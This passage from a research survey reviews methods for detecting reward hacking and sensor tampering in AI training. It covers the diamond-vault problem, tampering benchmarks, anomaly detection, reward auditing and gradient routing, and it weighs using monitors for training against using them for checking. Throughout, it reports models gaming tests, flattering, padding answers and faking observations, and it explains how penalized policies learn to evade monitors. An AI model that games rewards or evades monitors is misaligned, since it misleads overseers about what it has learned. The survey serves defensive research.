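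Panels are also expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a check that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers to each question, and measure how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric. The result, averaged per token, is

gap = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric).

A gap near zero means the policy already answers much as it would if it could read the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and came nearest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. A team could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, though four runs are few, and the gap presumably also fails to reflect anything the rubric omits.

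### When every sensor can be faked

Panels and internal checks both depend on the observations being genuine. If an agent tampers with its sensors, every scorer on a panel may receive the same false observations. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, by the Alignment Research Center, describes the problem with a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model may predict that the diamond will appear on camera either because it will still be there or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. The problem is to tell from the model's internal workings which reason is behind the prediction.

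In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built datasets for testing whether tampering can be detected. Each example describes a situation and includes several yes-or-no readings that are supposed to show whether some outcome occurred. In the trusted set, the situations are simple enough for people to know that every reading is correct. In the untrusted set, all the readings are sometimes positive even though the outcome didn't occur. The detector has to distinguish these fake positives from real ones without ever seeing a labelled fake.

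The idea behind the best method is that failed tampering tends to leave evidence. If somebody fakes one camera's picture and not the other's, the two disagree. An honest plan that fails usually makes both cameras report that the diamond is gone. The method uses this difference as follows:

1. Train a language model to predict the readings from the description.
2. Take the model's internal vector at the point where it predicts whether all the readings will be positive.
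3. Train a probe, which is a simple classifier on that vector, to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones with contradictory readings.
4. Apply the probe to untrusted examples in which every reading is positive. The ones that look most like the contradictory cases are suspect.

The team compared several detectors on four datasets, using language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that a real positive gets a better score than a fake one.

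| Dataset | Readings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three checks on a simulated vault after a short program has run | AUROC of 0.93 for the method above |
| Stories | What three inquiries would find about an AI's claimed profits | Same method best, but far from perfect |
| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | Same method better than simple baselines, but well short of the ceiling |
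| Program correctness | Results of 5 to 10 tests | No method clearly better than simple baselines |

The ceiling is the performance of a probe trained on the true outcomes. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the diamond result came to it. They write in one place that four methods came close and in another that none did. The two weakest datasets contain no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence, so they may be a poor test of a method that relies on such evidence.

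These experiments all used fixed examples taken from people, templates or GPT-4, so no agent was learning to produce fakes. The probe also needs contradictory readings to learn from, and training an agent would make them scarce because they earn no reward. The team suggests having people stage partial tampering, or training a separate model to produce it in a safe environment.

### Progress since 2023

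Other researchers made little use of these benchmarks at first. In a later review posted under the team's summary, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the reviewer counted two citations and knew of no work that used the datasets directly. The reviewer also doubted that people could build reliable, overlapping measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. This objection is weaker for a robot arm, whose results are physical and usually easy to check in several ways.

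Attempts to detect tampering from a model's internal signals have had mixed results. The research group EleutherAI trained models to answer accurately when a prompt began with one name and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with another, then tried to tell the two modes apart without labels. *MAD research update* reported an average AUROC of 0.95, but *MAD research update 2* reported much worse detection on tasks other than arithmetic when the group switched from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B. Llama had also learned the unreliable behaviour, but its internal vectors for the two modes were closer together. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many internal signals and scoring rules. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked well in all cases.

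Monitors that read an agent's transcript have done better. METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of labelled agent runs, includes tests of language models that were only prompted to spot bad behaviour. The best reached AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91 on two kinds of bad behaviour. This problem is easier than the one in the vault, because people could review the transcripts and decide what happened. The harder case, in which every available reading is false and nobody can label an example, doesn't seem to have a dependable solution yet.

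### Training an auditor on the scorer's internal signals

A reward model that gives a good answer and a bad one the same score may still represent them differently internally. Beigi and colleagues use such differences in Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), a method for language models that they published in February 2026. ARA has two stages, and the reward model stays frozen in both.

In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker searches for answers that the reward model scores too highly. A small network called the Auditor takes the reward model's internal vector for each answer, from just before the final score, and estimates the probability A that the answer is genuine. Training alternates between the two, so the Auditor keeps training on new exploits. It also trains on older exploits that it had missed, so that it doesn't lose the ability to detect them.

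The Auditor's genuine examples are answers that people preferred. Choosing exploits is harder, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good. The team ranks them by

S = (1 − C) × G.

G is the amount by which the answer's score exceeds that of the answer people preferred, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C measures how closely the internal direction in which the answer differs from the rejected one matches that of the preferred answer. Suppose the rejected answer scores 0.4, the preferred one 0.8 and the Hacker's 1.0. Then G = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If C is 0.2, S is 0.4, which makes the answer suspicious. If C is 1, S is 0, and the high score probably reflects quality.

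In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on the gated reward

R_gated = R × A^γ,

where R is the reward model's score and γ sets how severe the gate is. The team tested the Auditor on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits that all had high scores. The reward model gave them almost the same average, 0.91 and 0.89, but the Auditor's average A was 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. (The formula needs scores that are never negative, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.)

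The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. For the "retrained scorer" column, the team added the Hacker's answers to the reward model's training data and did not use an Auditor.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained scorer | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering instead of correct answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
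| Programs that game their tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor adds something beyond the Hacker's data, although gaming was still almost five times as common as before training. GPT-4 decided which programs counted as gaming, but in the team's own comparison it was worse than the Auditor at telling exploits from genuine answers. ARA's advantage over ordinary training is small on the held-out tests, which are a better check.

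The Auditor's accuracy also depends on which answers it is tested on. Beigi and colleagues report that at the chosen settings it misjudged between 4% and 9% of answers of either kind. Those error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.85 for each type of exploit. Elsewhere they report an average of 0.82, so the figures must come from different sets of answers.

An Auditor trained on flattery detected padded answers fairly well, and one trained on padded answers did the same for flattery, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and gamed programs was weaker, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.62, not far above guessing. An Auditor is therefore likely to miss exploits that differ much from those it trained on. The method also requires access to the reward model's internals, and nobody has shown that it works for a robot scorer. It could help with the wrong-drawer error only if Robometer's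 internal vector distinguishes the two cases, which its scores barely do.

Training on the gated reward optimizes the policy against the Auditor as well as the scorer. Beigi and colleagues keep the Auditor fixed in the second stage, arguing that the Hacker has already exposed it to stronger pressure than ordinary training would. This is plausible for short runs, but a fixed Auditor can't learn from anything new the policy does.

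### Confining what the policy learns from flagged attempts

Penalizing what a monitor flags can teach a policy hacks that the monitor doesn't flag. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces GRAFT, a method that leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which parameters learn from an attempt. GRAFT is based on gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced to confine what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network.

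GRAFT adds two groups of new neurons to every layer of a language model and freezes the model's original parameters. One group, "retain", is meant for wanted behaviour, and the other, "forget", for unwanted behaviour. The model attempts each task with both groups switched on and receives the normal reward. The updates are then

- retain group: (unflagged attempts) + 0 × (flagged attempts) + (practice attempts), and
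- forget group: (unflagged attempts) + 2 × (flagged attempts).

The practice attempts come from a separate set of tasks with no opportunity to hack. The model does these with only the retain group switched on, so that it learns to work without the forget group, which the developers delete after training.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code that included its own test, which gave it several ways to cheat. The monitor detected only one of them. A model trained with a penalty for flagged attempts still cheated about 26% of the time. Under GRAFT, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of attempts during training, but cheating of every kind fell almost to zero once the team deleted the forget group. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the final model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.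 When the team updated both groups on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the reduction depended on the monitor's sorting.

Cheats that the monitor never flagged also disappeared, which is harder to explain because they would have updated the retain group too. In the puzzles, the model had probably found the detectable cheat first. That cheat already earned full reward, so the model had little to gain from trying others. This protection would fail if an undetected cheat were easier to find or earned more reward.

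That can't be the whole explanation, though. Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, on six toy tasks. On some of them, the model kept using undetectable hacks throughout training, yet GRAFT still reduced hacking more than any other method they tried. The forget group may make all hacks more likely, which would leave the retain group less to learn from the unflagged ones. Ward and colleagues say their evidence for this is limited.

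The team also tested a version without reinforcement learning, training Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding agents. Half of the recordings contained reward hacking, and the team labelled a fifth of those. When the team then told the trained model to look for hacks in 99 new tasks, it hacked in none of them, compared with roughly 30% for both the untrained model and one trained only on honest recordings. Without that instruction, most methods hacked in under 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each result comes from a single training run. The team chose the labelled recordings at random, whereas a real monitor would tend to miss the same kinds of hack repeatedly.

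GRAFT often reduces performance. Useful skills can end up in the forget group and disappear with it. If the model hacks in every attempt, it also has no honest attempts to learn from. Without the practice attempts, performance on two of the six toy tasks fell almost to zero. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, tasks with a single answer, and simple rule-based monitors. Ward and colleagues haven't tested GRAFT with a language-model monitor, which a large developer would be more likely to use.

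GRAFT also lets the policy misbehave during training. This matters little in a puzzle, but a robot arm would knock over real cameras while its forget group learned to do so. GRAFT also needs a monitor that recognizes at least some of the hacks. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to work without labelled examples. The method suppressed about 63% of the hacking, less than methods with labels achieve.

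### Using a monitor to train or to check

Suppose a monitor flags 2% of a trained policy's attempts. If the monitor had no influence on training, this is a fair estimate of how often the policy does things the monitor can detect. If flagged attempts lost reward during training, the 2% may only mean that the policy has learned what the monitor detects. For example, REALab's tampering detector did well on recorded episodes but much less well when used as a penalty.

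Keeping a monitor out of training may let the policy learn hacks that a penalty would have prevented. Ward and colleagues advise weighing that risk against the risk of teaching the policy to exploit the monitor. A team with several monitors can use some for penalties and others for routing, and it would be sensible to keep at least one out of training altogether.

Checking puts some pressure on a monitor too, but much less. Suppose 10% of training runs produce a policy that hacks, and the monitor catches four out of five of these and never flags an honest policy. If the team discards every flagged run and starts again with a new random seed, the share of hacking policies among those it keeps is

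0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%.

That is a large improvement on 10%, although the monitor can't detect any of the hacking policies that remain. The calculation also assumes that each new run is independent of the last. A team that adjusts its training method after every flag until the flags stop violates this assumption, because it is gradually optimizing against the monitor by hand.

With GRAFT, the monitor never affects the reward, so the policy isn't rewarded for avoiding flags. But the retain group learns nothing from flagged attempts, so the final policy should draw few flags even if it hacks in other ways. Ward and colleagues needed a separate test program, which played no part in training, to show that the other cheats were gone.
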